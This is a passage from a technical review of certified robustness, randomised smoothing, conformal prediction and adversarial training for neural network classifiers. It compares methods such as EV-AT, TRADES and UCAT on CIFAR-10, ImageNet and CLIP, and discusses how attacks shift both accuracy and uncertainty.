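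Decision robustness means that the averaged prediction keeps its label at every permitted input. It can differ widely from probabilistic robustness. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally probable networks, and a different perturbation fools each of them. Probabilistic robustness is zero because every network has an adversarial example. But at least nine of the ten are right at any one input, so the average will usually be right.

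*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) derived a certified lower bound on probabilistic robustness, and the 2023 paper extended the method to upper bounds and to decision robustness. The lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ takes three steps:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and put an interval around each weight, which makes a box in weight space.
2. Pass the whole box of weights and the whole region of permitted inputs through the network together, keeping an upper and a lower limit for every neuron. If the limits at the output rule out a wrong answer, every network in the box is safe.
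3. Add up the posterior probability of the safe boxes, without counting any overlap twice.

For decision robustness, the method averages the worst outputs over the boxes and assumes the worst possible output for the part of the posterior outside them. If the boxes cover 95% of the posterior and the correct class gets at least 80% in every box, its averaged probability is at least 76%.

The method is hard to scale because a box has to contain every weight at once. Suppose the posterior has an independent Gaussian for each of 5,000 weights. A box that reaches 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean holds 98.8% of the probability for each weight, but only about $10^{-27}$ of the joint probability. A box that reaches 4.5 standard deviations holds 97% of the joint probability for 5,000 weights, but only 4% for 471,000. Wider boxes capture more of the posterior but loosen the limits in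 step 2.

These are about the sizes of network that Wicker and colleagues certified. For networks of about 5,000 parameters, used for avoiding aircraft collisions, certifying each property took less than a second. The largest network, with 471,000 parameters, distinguished two classes of traffic sign in small colour images, and it needed adversarial training before the certificates were useful. For one speed-limit sign, they proved that the probability of the correct class stays at least 0.81 under perturbations of up to 2/255.

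They also certified a refusal for a nonsense sign. No image within 2/255 of the sign gets a probability above 0.75 for either class, so a system with that threshold will refuse them all. The proof rules out an overconfidence attack for that image and budget. The posterior determines the probabilities in the guarantee, but the limits passed through the network extend it to every permitted input. A wider posterior makes those limits harder to keep tight.

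Comparisons of certified robustness also need many training runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness and compared their gains with the spread between models that differ only in random seed. For MNIST models, the standard deviation across seeds was larger than the biggest gain in any of the papers, 9.85%. For models trained on a second dataset, Mars Frost, it was significantly larger than every gain but one. If a Bayesian network beat an ordinary one by five points in a single run, that would therefore be very weak evidence that the Bayesian approach improves certified robustness.

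A different kind of guarantee concerns the average loss on new data, not the answer for one input. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, build the attacker into the posterior. A linear model predicts $\theta^\top x$, so a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can shift the prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|$, and the worst squared error is

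$$\left(|y - \theta^\top x| + \epsilon\|\theta\|\right)^2.$$

With an error of 1 on the clean input, $\|\theta\| = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attack doubles the error and quadruples the loss. The robust posterior favours weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Sabanayagam and colleagues then use PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the loss on new data using the training data and the distance between posterior and prior. In their experiments, the robust posterior withstood attacks better than the ordinary one. The term $\epsilon\|\theta\|$ again limits how fast the output changes, and an ordinary Bayesian posterior has no equivalent term.

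### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, whose standard version Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, works with any classifier. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. If the correct class wins with probability $p$, then after any perturbation of $L_2$ length $r$ it still wins with a probability of at least

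$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

In randomized smoothing, the predicted label does not change as long as its probability under Gaussian noise exceeds one half. If that probability is $p$ at the original input and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal CDF. For $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

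This follows from the worst case, in which the classifier is right on 90% of the noisy copies and all its mistakes lie on one side, beyond a flat boundary. For Gaussian noise, that boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the input, a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the input straight towards the boundary must move it by 0.64 before half the noisy copies fall on the wrong side. For any other arrangement of the mistakes, the attacker must move the input at least as far.

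A radius of 0.64 covers every change of up to about 3/255 per value on a CIFAR-10 image. Covering 8/255 with the same noise takes a radius of 1.74, which requires $p$ to be at least 0.99975. Because $p$ isn't known exactly, the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from a finite number of votes. For that bound to reach 0.99975 with 99.9% confidence, about 27,000 noisy copies must all be classified correctly. More noise would also increase the radius, but $\sigma = 0.5$ is already half the range of a pixel value, and adding more makes images harder to classify.

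The 90% in this calculation is the share of noisy copies of the input that the network assigns to one class. A softmax confidence of 90% gives no certified radius, however well calibrated it is. The share also doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, since a network can give the same wrong answer on every noisy copy. The guarantee comes from the noise, which prevents $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from changing by more than $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. This limit doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it holds with any feature extractor, unlike the bounds for Gaussian processes. A probabilistic head could enlarge the radius only by classifying more of the noisy copies correctly.

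Kopetzki and colleagues used the same method to certify uncertainty in Dirichlet networks, which classify inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. If a network classifies 90% of an input's noisy copies as unfamiliar at $\sigma = 0.5$, no perturbation shorter than 0.64 can make it classify the majority as familiar.

Smoothing can also combine noise with a model's own randomness. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) covers models that predict several possible outcomes, including Bayesian neural networks. For example, a car at a junction may turn at once or wait, and ordinary smoothing for numerical predictions would average the two into a path no driver would take. The paper's method groups the noisy predictions into clusters, discards outliers and averages within each cluster. It guarantees that, for every perturbation up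 to a given length, the prediction falls within certain regions with at least a stated probability.

On data from a driving simulator, the clustered predictions were on average 27% closer to the true distribution than those of the best earlier smoothing method. For a simulated drone, clustering cut collisions by 90%. These figures measure prediction quality, not the size of the certified radius. The probability in the guarantee covers both the random weights and the noise, but the allowance for an attacker is still $r/\sigma$, which depends on the noise alone.

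### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a stated probability, such as 90%. It requires some held-out examples and a trained model, which doesn't have to be calibrated. Each held-out example gets a score, for instance 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct label. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

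If the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. Like calibration, this 90% coverage is an average over inputs, so coverage may be much lower on difficult ones.

An attacked input doesn't come from the same distribution, so the counting argument no longer applies. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. If an attack changes the model's output for a stop sign from 94% "stop" to 98% "yield", the set changes from "stop" alone to "yield" alone. If the attacker can do this to every image, coverage drops to zero, while the small sets still suggest high confidence.

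Robust versions raise the threshold by $M$, the most that an attack can add to the correct label's score. If that score was at or below the old threshold before the attack, it is at or below the new one afterwards, so coverage stays at 90% or more. Randomised smoothing provides a value for $M$. The score is $-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_y(x))$, where $\bar p_y(x)$ is the probability of label $y$ averaged over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can raise this score by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$, so $M = \epsilon/\sigma$.

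The price is larger sets. Take $\sigma = 0.5$ and an ordinary threshold that admits labels with an averaged probability of at least 30%:

| $L_2$ budget | Increase in threshold | Lowest probability admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 1.74 | 3.5 | 0.003% |

For an image with averaged probabilities of 55% for cat, 25% for dog, 16% for fox and 4% for wolf, the ordinary set contains only the cat. At a budget of 0.25, the set also includes the dog and the fox. The last row corresponds to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the set would usually contain nearly every class. The held-out scores, which reflect how uncertain the model is on ordinary data, determine the 90%, while the protection against the attacker comes entirely from $\epsilon/\sigma$.

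The coverage guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the sets. An attacker who flattens the probabilities can make the model return a long list of labels, which satisfies the guarantee but is about as useful as a refusal.

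## Uncertainty in place of adversarial training, or together with it

Adversarial training provides no certificate, but it is the leading defence by measured robust accuracy. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared seven versions of it on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The networks kept 48% to 56% accuracy, depending on the version and on how the training images were varied. At the same budget, the Bayesian networks that Feng and colleagues trained on clean images kept 4% to 5% accuracy under PGD, about the same as an ordinary network.

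Sournac's team trained a 34-layer wide residual network and Feng's team used the smaller ResNet-18, but size explains little of the gap. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) lists three adversarially trained ResNet-18s with robust accuracies of 51%, 52% and 56%. The attacks also differed, but this favours the Bayesian networks, which faced PGD, a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

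The three ResNet-18s come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models mostly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Ledda's team took 15 CIFAR-10 models from it in 2024, and the strongest had 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Bayesian uncertainty does very badly on CIFAR-10 as a replacement for adversarial training, but the case for using both is much better. Even the 71% model gets more than a quarter of attacked images wrong, and refusing to answer could remove many of those errors. Refusal fails on an undefended network because the attacker can move an image's features all the way to another class. Adversarial training limits that movement, so more of the successful attacks should end near the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high. In the earlier example with a cat at 0 and a dog at 4, this is the middle range of $L_2$, where the attacker can change the label but can't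 get the image accepted.

### Early combinations

In 2018, Xuanqing Liu and three co-authors proposed Adv-BNN, which uses attacked images to learn a probability distribution over a network's weights. They reported accuracy 14 percentage points higher than with ordinary adversarial training under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. Roland Zimmermann objected in a 2019 comment that their attack did not properly account for the network's randomness. He found no strong evidence that Adv-BNN was more robust when he used an attack that did.

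Bayesian Adversarial Learning, which Ye and Zhu also proposed in 2018, alternates between sampling attacked data given the current weights and sampling weights given the current attacked data. This would be a standard way to sample from a posterior if the two conditional distributions came from one joint distribution. Arce and colleagues prove that no such joint distribution exists, so the method is not strictly Bayesian, though it could still work in practice.

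Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele introduced in 2020, teaches the network to be uncertain about attacked images. Its training target for an image with perturbation $\delta$ mixes the correct label with a uniform distribution. The weight on the correct label is

$$\lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{10}.$$

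With ten classes, a perturbation one tenth the size of the budget has $\lambda = 0.35$, so the target probability for the correct class is 41%. At half the budget the target is 10.1%, barely above the 10% of a uniform guess. Ordinary adversarial training sets no target beyond the edge of the ball, but a network trained to lower its confidence towards the edge may continue to do so outside it. Stutz and colleagues reported that low confidence carried over to larger perturbations and other norms.

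However, an attacker can easily make the network abstain, since it has been trained to do so even for perturbations well within the budget. The method suits a system in which a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

### Robust accuracy and the ranking of errors

For refusal to work, the network has to be more uncertain about its wrong answers than about its right ones. Sournac and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Their main measure, AUGRC, also takes accuracy into account. It is the share of all images that the model both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible refusal rate. For a model with accuracy $a$ and AUROC $R$,

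$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{(1-a)^2}{2} + a(1-a)(1-R).$$

The first term remains even with a perfect ranking, because a model that accepts more images than it classifies correctly must accept some errors. The second term is the amount that an imperfect ranking adds.

The table gives results under AutoAttack, with the simplest of the four ways of varying the training images. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that trains the network to classify clean images and penalises any difference between its predictions on clean and attacked images. IKL-AT uses another measure of that difference, and TRADES-EMFF adds Dirichlet outputs built from several sets of features. AWP, or adversarial weight perturbation, also shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during each update. EV-AT is the method that Sournac's team proposes.

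| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC | Part due to bad ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.1% | 51.6% | 97.5% | 12.3% | 0.6 |
| Standard with AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 0.9 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 93.0% | 12.8% | 1.7 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 93.9% | 11.3% | 1.5 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 93.2% | 11.3% | 1.7 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 93.2% | 14.0% | 1.7 |
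| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 97.0% | 10.7% | 0.7 |

IKL-AT had the highest robust accuracy, but it was worse than standard adversarial training at ranking its errors. The same happened with TRADES. Among the six older methods, the four that pull clean and attacked predictions together have an AUROC of 93% or 94%, while the two that simply train on attacked images have about 97%. If IKL-AT had ranked its errors as well as standard adversarial training did, its AUGRC would have been 10.2%, the lowest in the table.

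The difference affects what share of attacked images a model can answer at a given error rate. Sournac and colleagues calculated this share at a 5% error rate for models trained with another way of varying the images. It was 26% for TRADES with AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF.

The choice of attack inflates the AUROC of above 90%, which looks far better than the results for undefended Bayesian networks. Sournac and colleagues also tested some of the networks with 100 steps of PGD. PGD reduces accuracy less than AutoAttack does, but it worsened the standard method's AUGRC from 12.2% to 15.5%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52% in that comparison. If accuracy under PGD was at least that high, the formula puts AUROC at 84% or less, compared with 97% under AutoAttack.

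This is probably because the usual AutoAttack program returns the original image when all its attacks fail. The model's correct answers are then on clean images, which are easy to tell from successfully attacked ones. PGD returns a perturbed image whether or not it succeeds, so the model is also less certain when it is right. A real attacker may not replace failed attempts with the original image, so the PGD figures are more realistic.

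### Evidential adversarial training

EV-AT stands for evidential adversarial training. It uses a Dirichlet network, whose outputs $\alpha_c$ represent the evidence for each class. Sournac and colleagues work with the logarithms, $\eta_c = \log \alpha_c$. During training, a PGD attack looks for the permitted perturbation that changes these logarithms most, and the network then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{evidence}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\, D(\eta, \eta^{\text{adv}}).$$

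The first term rewards evidence for the correct label on the clean image and penalises evidence for incorrect labels. The second, the alignment term, keeps the outputs for the clean and attacked images close. $D$ is the same measure of difference as in IKL-AT.

Logarithms are convenient because limiting how much they change limits the change in both the prediction and the amount of evidence. If an attack changes every $\eta_c$ by at most $\rho$, it changes the total evidence by at most a factor of $e^{\rho}$ and each class probability by at most a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.2$, a class that has 90% probability before the attack stays above 60%. Training encourages a small $\rho$ but doesn't guarantee one, so this doesn't certify robustness for any particular image.

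Averaged over clean and attacked images and all four ways of varying the training data, EV-AT reached an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUGRC of 6.5%. The best older method, TRADES with AWP, reached 70.3% and 7.7%. EV-AT also did better on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where it kept 19.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 18.5% for IKL-AT.

IKL-AT is the closest thing to a control, because it has the same learning rate, weight perturbation and measure of difference, but an ordinary output. The two methods are almost equal in robust accuracy:

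| Variation of training images | Clean, IKL-AT | Clean, EV-AT | Attacked, IKL-AT | Attacked, EV-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.0% | 88.2% | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| Cutout | 82.7% | 87.4% | 55.9% | 56.5% |
| AutoAugment | 85.3% | 88.4% | 55.9% | 55.9% |

The evidential output raised clean accuracy by three to five points and improved the ranking of errors, but left resistance to the attack about the same. That helps a system that can refuse to make a prediction, but it supports adding uncertainty to adversarial training, not relying on it for robustness.

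The gain in ranking is also less certain than the first table suggests. When Sournac and colleagues used predictive entropy as the score for every method and attacked with 100 steps of PGD, EV-AT had an AUGRC of 13.1% and TRADES with AWP had 13.4%. They don't describe a test in which the attacker tries to lower the uncertainty of a wrong answer, as PGD+ does. The training attack disturbs the evidence in any direction, so it may protect somewhat against such an attacker, but nobody has measured how much.

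### What each part contributes

Sournac and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 86.9% | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on clean images | 83.9% | 55.2% | 93.1% |
| No weight perturbation | 87.0% | 50.0% | 95.1% |
| No alignment of clean and attacked outputs | 39.3% | 1.0% | 90.6% |

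Replacing the evidential loss with cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by only one point, but it also lowered AUROC to 93%, the level of older methods of this type. So the improved ranking seems to come from the evidential loss, while most of the robustness comes from the alignment and the weight perturbation.

The evidential network in the last row, trained without adversarial alignment, kept 1% accuracy under attack, and its clean accuracy fell to 39%, when an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets about 93%. The paper's main text reports only the average of clean and robust accuracy, 20.1%, which could be misread as the accuracy under attack. The training had failed, and the cause could be either the weight perturbation, which was still switched on, or the other settings, which were chosen for the complete method.

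This run shows that the recipe needs the alignment term, but it is poor evidence about evidential networks trained properly on clean data. The Dirichlet networks that Kopetzki and colleagues attacked are better evidence because they had learned their clean tasks normally. Some of them still became more certain under attack.

Aligning the class probabilities instead of the logarithms gave the highest AUROC of any variant, 99.3%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.6%. AUROC should therefore be read alongside accuracy, because it measures how well uncertainty separates the network's mistakes from its correct predictions, not how many mistakes it makes.

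### How far an attacker can move the uncertainty

Adversarial training aims to keep the predicted label correct, so it might leave the uncertainty score open to attack. Ledda and colleagues examined this using the "uncertainty span", the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce for an image within the perturbation budget. The wider the span, the more an attacker can raise the entropy to force refusals or lower it to hide mistakes.

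They first explain why adversarially trained models tend to be underconfident. Take two classes and an image that belongs to the first with probability $z$. Ordinary training has the lowest expected loss when the model outputs $z$. Now suppose an attacker can always take $\beta$ off the probability of whichever label is correct. If the model outputs $\alpha$ for the first class, the expected loss is

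$$-z \log(\alpha - \beta) - (1-z)\log(1 - \alpha - \beta),$$

which is lowest at

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1).$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best output is 0.82, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits. The best output is less confident because the attacker would increase the loss on confident answers.

Ledda and colleagues infer that such a model resists both kinds of attack on uncertainty, because an attacker who wants false confidence has to start from a higher entropy, and one who wants maximum uncertainty has to reach the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder. Neither argument proves that the span is small. An attacker who can't change an image's label may still be able to lower the model's confidence to 51%, which any sensible threshold would reject. The derivation also covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium.

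The measurements give more direct support. The team ran 150 steps of PGD on 8,000 images from each dataset, against the 15 CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models. On CIFAR-10, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats (entropy measured with natural logarithms) across models, excluding one whose gradients they considered unreliable. Complete uncertainty among ten classes is 2.30 nats, so an attacker could move the entropy of a typical image by 15% to 40% of the full scale. On ImageNet, the spans were 20% to 33% of the full scale.

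The paper doesn't include the same measurement for an undefended model, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training narrowed the span. For that comparison, it relies on the team's 2023 attacks, which could make a model appear more certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones.

Higher robust accuracy was only loosely associated with a narrower span. A wide residual network with 63.9% robust accuracy had the widest span, 0.92, while a ResNet-18 with 52.5% had a span of 0.34. The ResNet-18's span was narrow partly because the model was underconfident in general, with confidence on clean images about 39 percentage points below its accuracy. A model that always gave every class 10% would have a span of zero and be useless, so a narrow span is useful only if the model's uncertainty is informative.

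Ledda and colleagues checked this by mixing CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten unfamiliar classes and attacking only the unfamiliar ones, to make the models confident about them. At a budget of 8/255, the AUROC for telling the two groups apart fell from 0.84 to 0.67 for one of the most robust networks, and from 0.84 to 0.35, well below chance, for the network with the widest span. Adversarial training usually limited the damage from an attack not used in training, but unevenly, and the exception would not have been apparent from the usual leaderboard score.

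### Attacks that lower CLIP's entropy

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions, on 16 datasets with a perturbation limit of only 1/255. On most datasets, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack lowered both CLIP's accuracy and the entropy of its predictions, although none of these attacks targeted entropy. A rule that rejected high-entropy images would therefore have favoured attacked images over clean ones.

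Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to correct this. Their method, UCAT, turns the similarity between the image and the description of class $k$ into a Dirichlet parameter,

$$\alpha_k = \exp\left(\frac{\text{similarity}_k + 1}{0.07}\right).$$

It then trains the image encoder, with the text encoder frozen, to classify attacked images correctly and to keep each one's Dirichlet distribution close to that of the clean image. After this training, attacked images generally had higher entropy than clean ones, as a rule that refuses high-entropy inputs requires.

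The table gives average accuracy over the 16 datasets after fine-tuning on one of them, Tiny-ImageNet. All the fine-tuned versions include adversarial training:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial training alone | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| With alignment of class probabilities | 45.1% | 28.8% |
| With alignment of Dirichlet distributions | 54.2% | 30.6% |

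As with EV-AT, nearly all the robustness came from adversarial training, and the Dirichlet alignment mainly recovered clean accuracy. When all the similarities rise or fall together, the Dirichlet parameters change but the class probabilities don't, so aligning the parameters preserves more of what CLIP learned in pretraining. Swapping the two distributions in the penalty lowered clean accuracy to 36.7%.

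The robustness figures are somewhat inflated, because Lu's team ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for CLIP without fine-tuning, 0.5% in one comparison and 5.6% in another.

These Dirichlet parameters work well as a training signal, but they probably don't measure evidence in the literal sense of counting what the model has seen. A similarity of 0.25 gives an $\alpha_k$ of about 57 million, so by the usual formula CLIP would have almost no epistemic uncertainty about anything. To get usable values, Lu and colleagues applied a further smoothing function and used a different temperature for epistemic uncertainty than for data noise.

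The method also depends on CLIP being right about the clean image, because keeping an attacked prediction close to a bad clean prediction doesn't help much. On satellite photographs, which CLIP classifies poorly, UCAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for adversarial training alone.

### Training on a distribution of attacks

Standard adversarial training prepares for the single worst perturbation it can find. The Bayesian framework of Arce and colleagues assumes instead that the defender is unsure what the attacker will do. It describes the attacker by a probability distribution $p(x'|x, \theta)$ over altered inputs, and the likelihood of a training label becomes an average over that distribution:

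$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot|x,\theta)}\left[p(y|x',\theta)\right].$$

The distribution over perturbations can come from one attack with added noise, a mixture of several attacks, or a second network trained to generate attacks. If all the probability is on the worst perturbation, the method reduces to adversarial training.

Averaging the loss over attacks gives less protection against an attacker who can pick the worst case. Suppose a model gives the correct label 90% probability under attack A and 10% under attack B. The worst-case loss is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$, and training on it concentrates on B. If the defender considers the two attacks equally likely, the practical version of the method averages the two losses to get 1.20, and some of the training effort goes to A. A white-box attacker, who knows the model, will always choose B. A distribution over attacks makes more sense when attackers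 have limited knowledge or when the defender doesn't know which kinds of attack to expect.

In the experiments, all the networks were Bayesian and trained with variational inference. The $L_2$ budget on MNIST was 2:

| Training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| One-step adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with random noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
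| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Attacks from a learned network | 96% | 81% | 60% |

Adversarial training can do much better than 14%. The baseline was trained only on one-step attacks, while Mądry and colleagues' method uses several steps of PGD. Adding random noise to the one-step attacks raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%. Both networks were Bayesian, so the posterior can't explain the gain. Comparison with a non-Bayesian network trained on the same noisy attacks, or with a baseline trained on full PGD, would show whether the Bayesian part adds anything.

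The uncertainty estimates were still poor under attack. The mixture-trained network had an average log loss of 2.88 under PGD, although it classified 70% of the digits correctly. A model that assigned each digit a 10% probability would have scored 2.30, so the network must have made some mistakes with extremely high confidence. The mixture-trained network did better in a test of refusal with unfamiliar images, where it and the network trained on learned attacks beat the alternatives at every attack strength.

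Arce and colleagues also tried to infer the original image from a suspicious one at prediction time. The better version of this method kept 81% accuracy under PGD, but its log loss on clean digits was 3.46, again worse than a uniform guess.

The framework looks more useful for predicting numbers, where fewer defences exist. On the wine dataset, an attack raised the typical error in the predicted quality score from 0.75 to about 15 for an undefended network, and from 0.79 to 0.90 for one trained against a learned attacker.

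### What adversarial training costs

The most obvious drawback of adversarial training is the computation it takes. Finding each perturbation with ten steps of PGD takes ten passes forwards and backwards through the network, and the weight update takes another, so training takes about 11 times as long as usual. In Sournac and colleagues' experiments, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 363 seconds with EV-AT, or about 20 hours for the full 200 passes. TRADES with AWP would need about 30 hours. The evidential output accounts for very little of EV-AT's time, since IKL-AT took 354 seconds per pass. A developer who already uses adversarial training can therefore get better uncertainty estimates with almost no extra computation.

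One-step attacks take much less compute, but they can fail, as the 14% in the last table shows. Results can also vary between runs. With one way of varying the training images, TRADES averaged 47.7% robust accuracy over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy as well. The networks in Sournac's benchmark classified 81% to 89% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. UCAT lowered CLIP's average clean accuracy by about ten points when Lu's team fine-tuned it on Tiny-ImageNet, but by only about four on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. More training data can also help a network trained from scratch. One model in Ledda's comparison, trained partly on extra images made by a diffusion model, reached 93.3% accuracy on clean images and 70.7% under attack. But it was also a much larger network, so it avoided part of the accuracy loss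 by using more computing power.

Finally, training covers only the perturbations it includes. An attacker who changes four pixel values by 0.25 each moves the image an $L_2$ distance of only 0.5, a standard budget for that norm, but each change is about eight times the largest that a network trained at 8/255 has seen. Protection also weakens when the attack's budget is larger than the one used in training. Lu and colleagues tested a version of UCAT trained at 1/255 on photographs with several correct labels. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for the top three labels was 42 without an attack, 37 at 1/255 and 22 at 4/255.

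Training on larger perturbations helps defend against them but lowers clean accuracy further. When Lu's team doubled the maximum training perturbation to 2/255 and used ten attack steps instead of two, UCAT's average clean accuracy fell from 54.2% to 45.2%. A developer therefore has to decide in advance how strong an attacker to prepare for, knowing that the model will be less accurate on ordinary images whether or not anyone attacks it.
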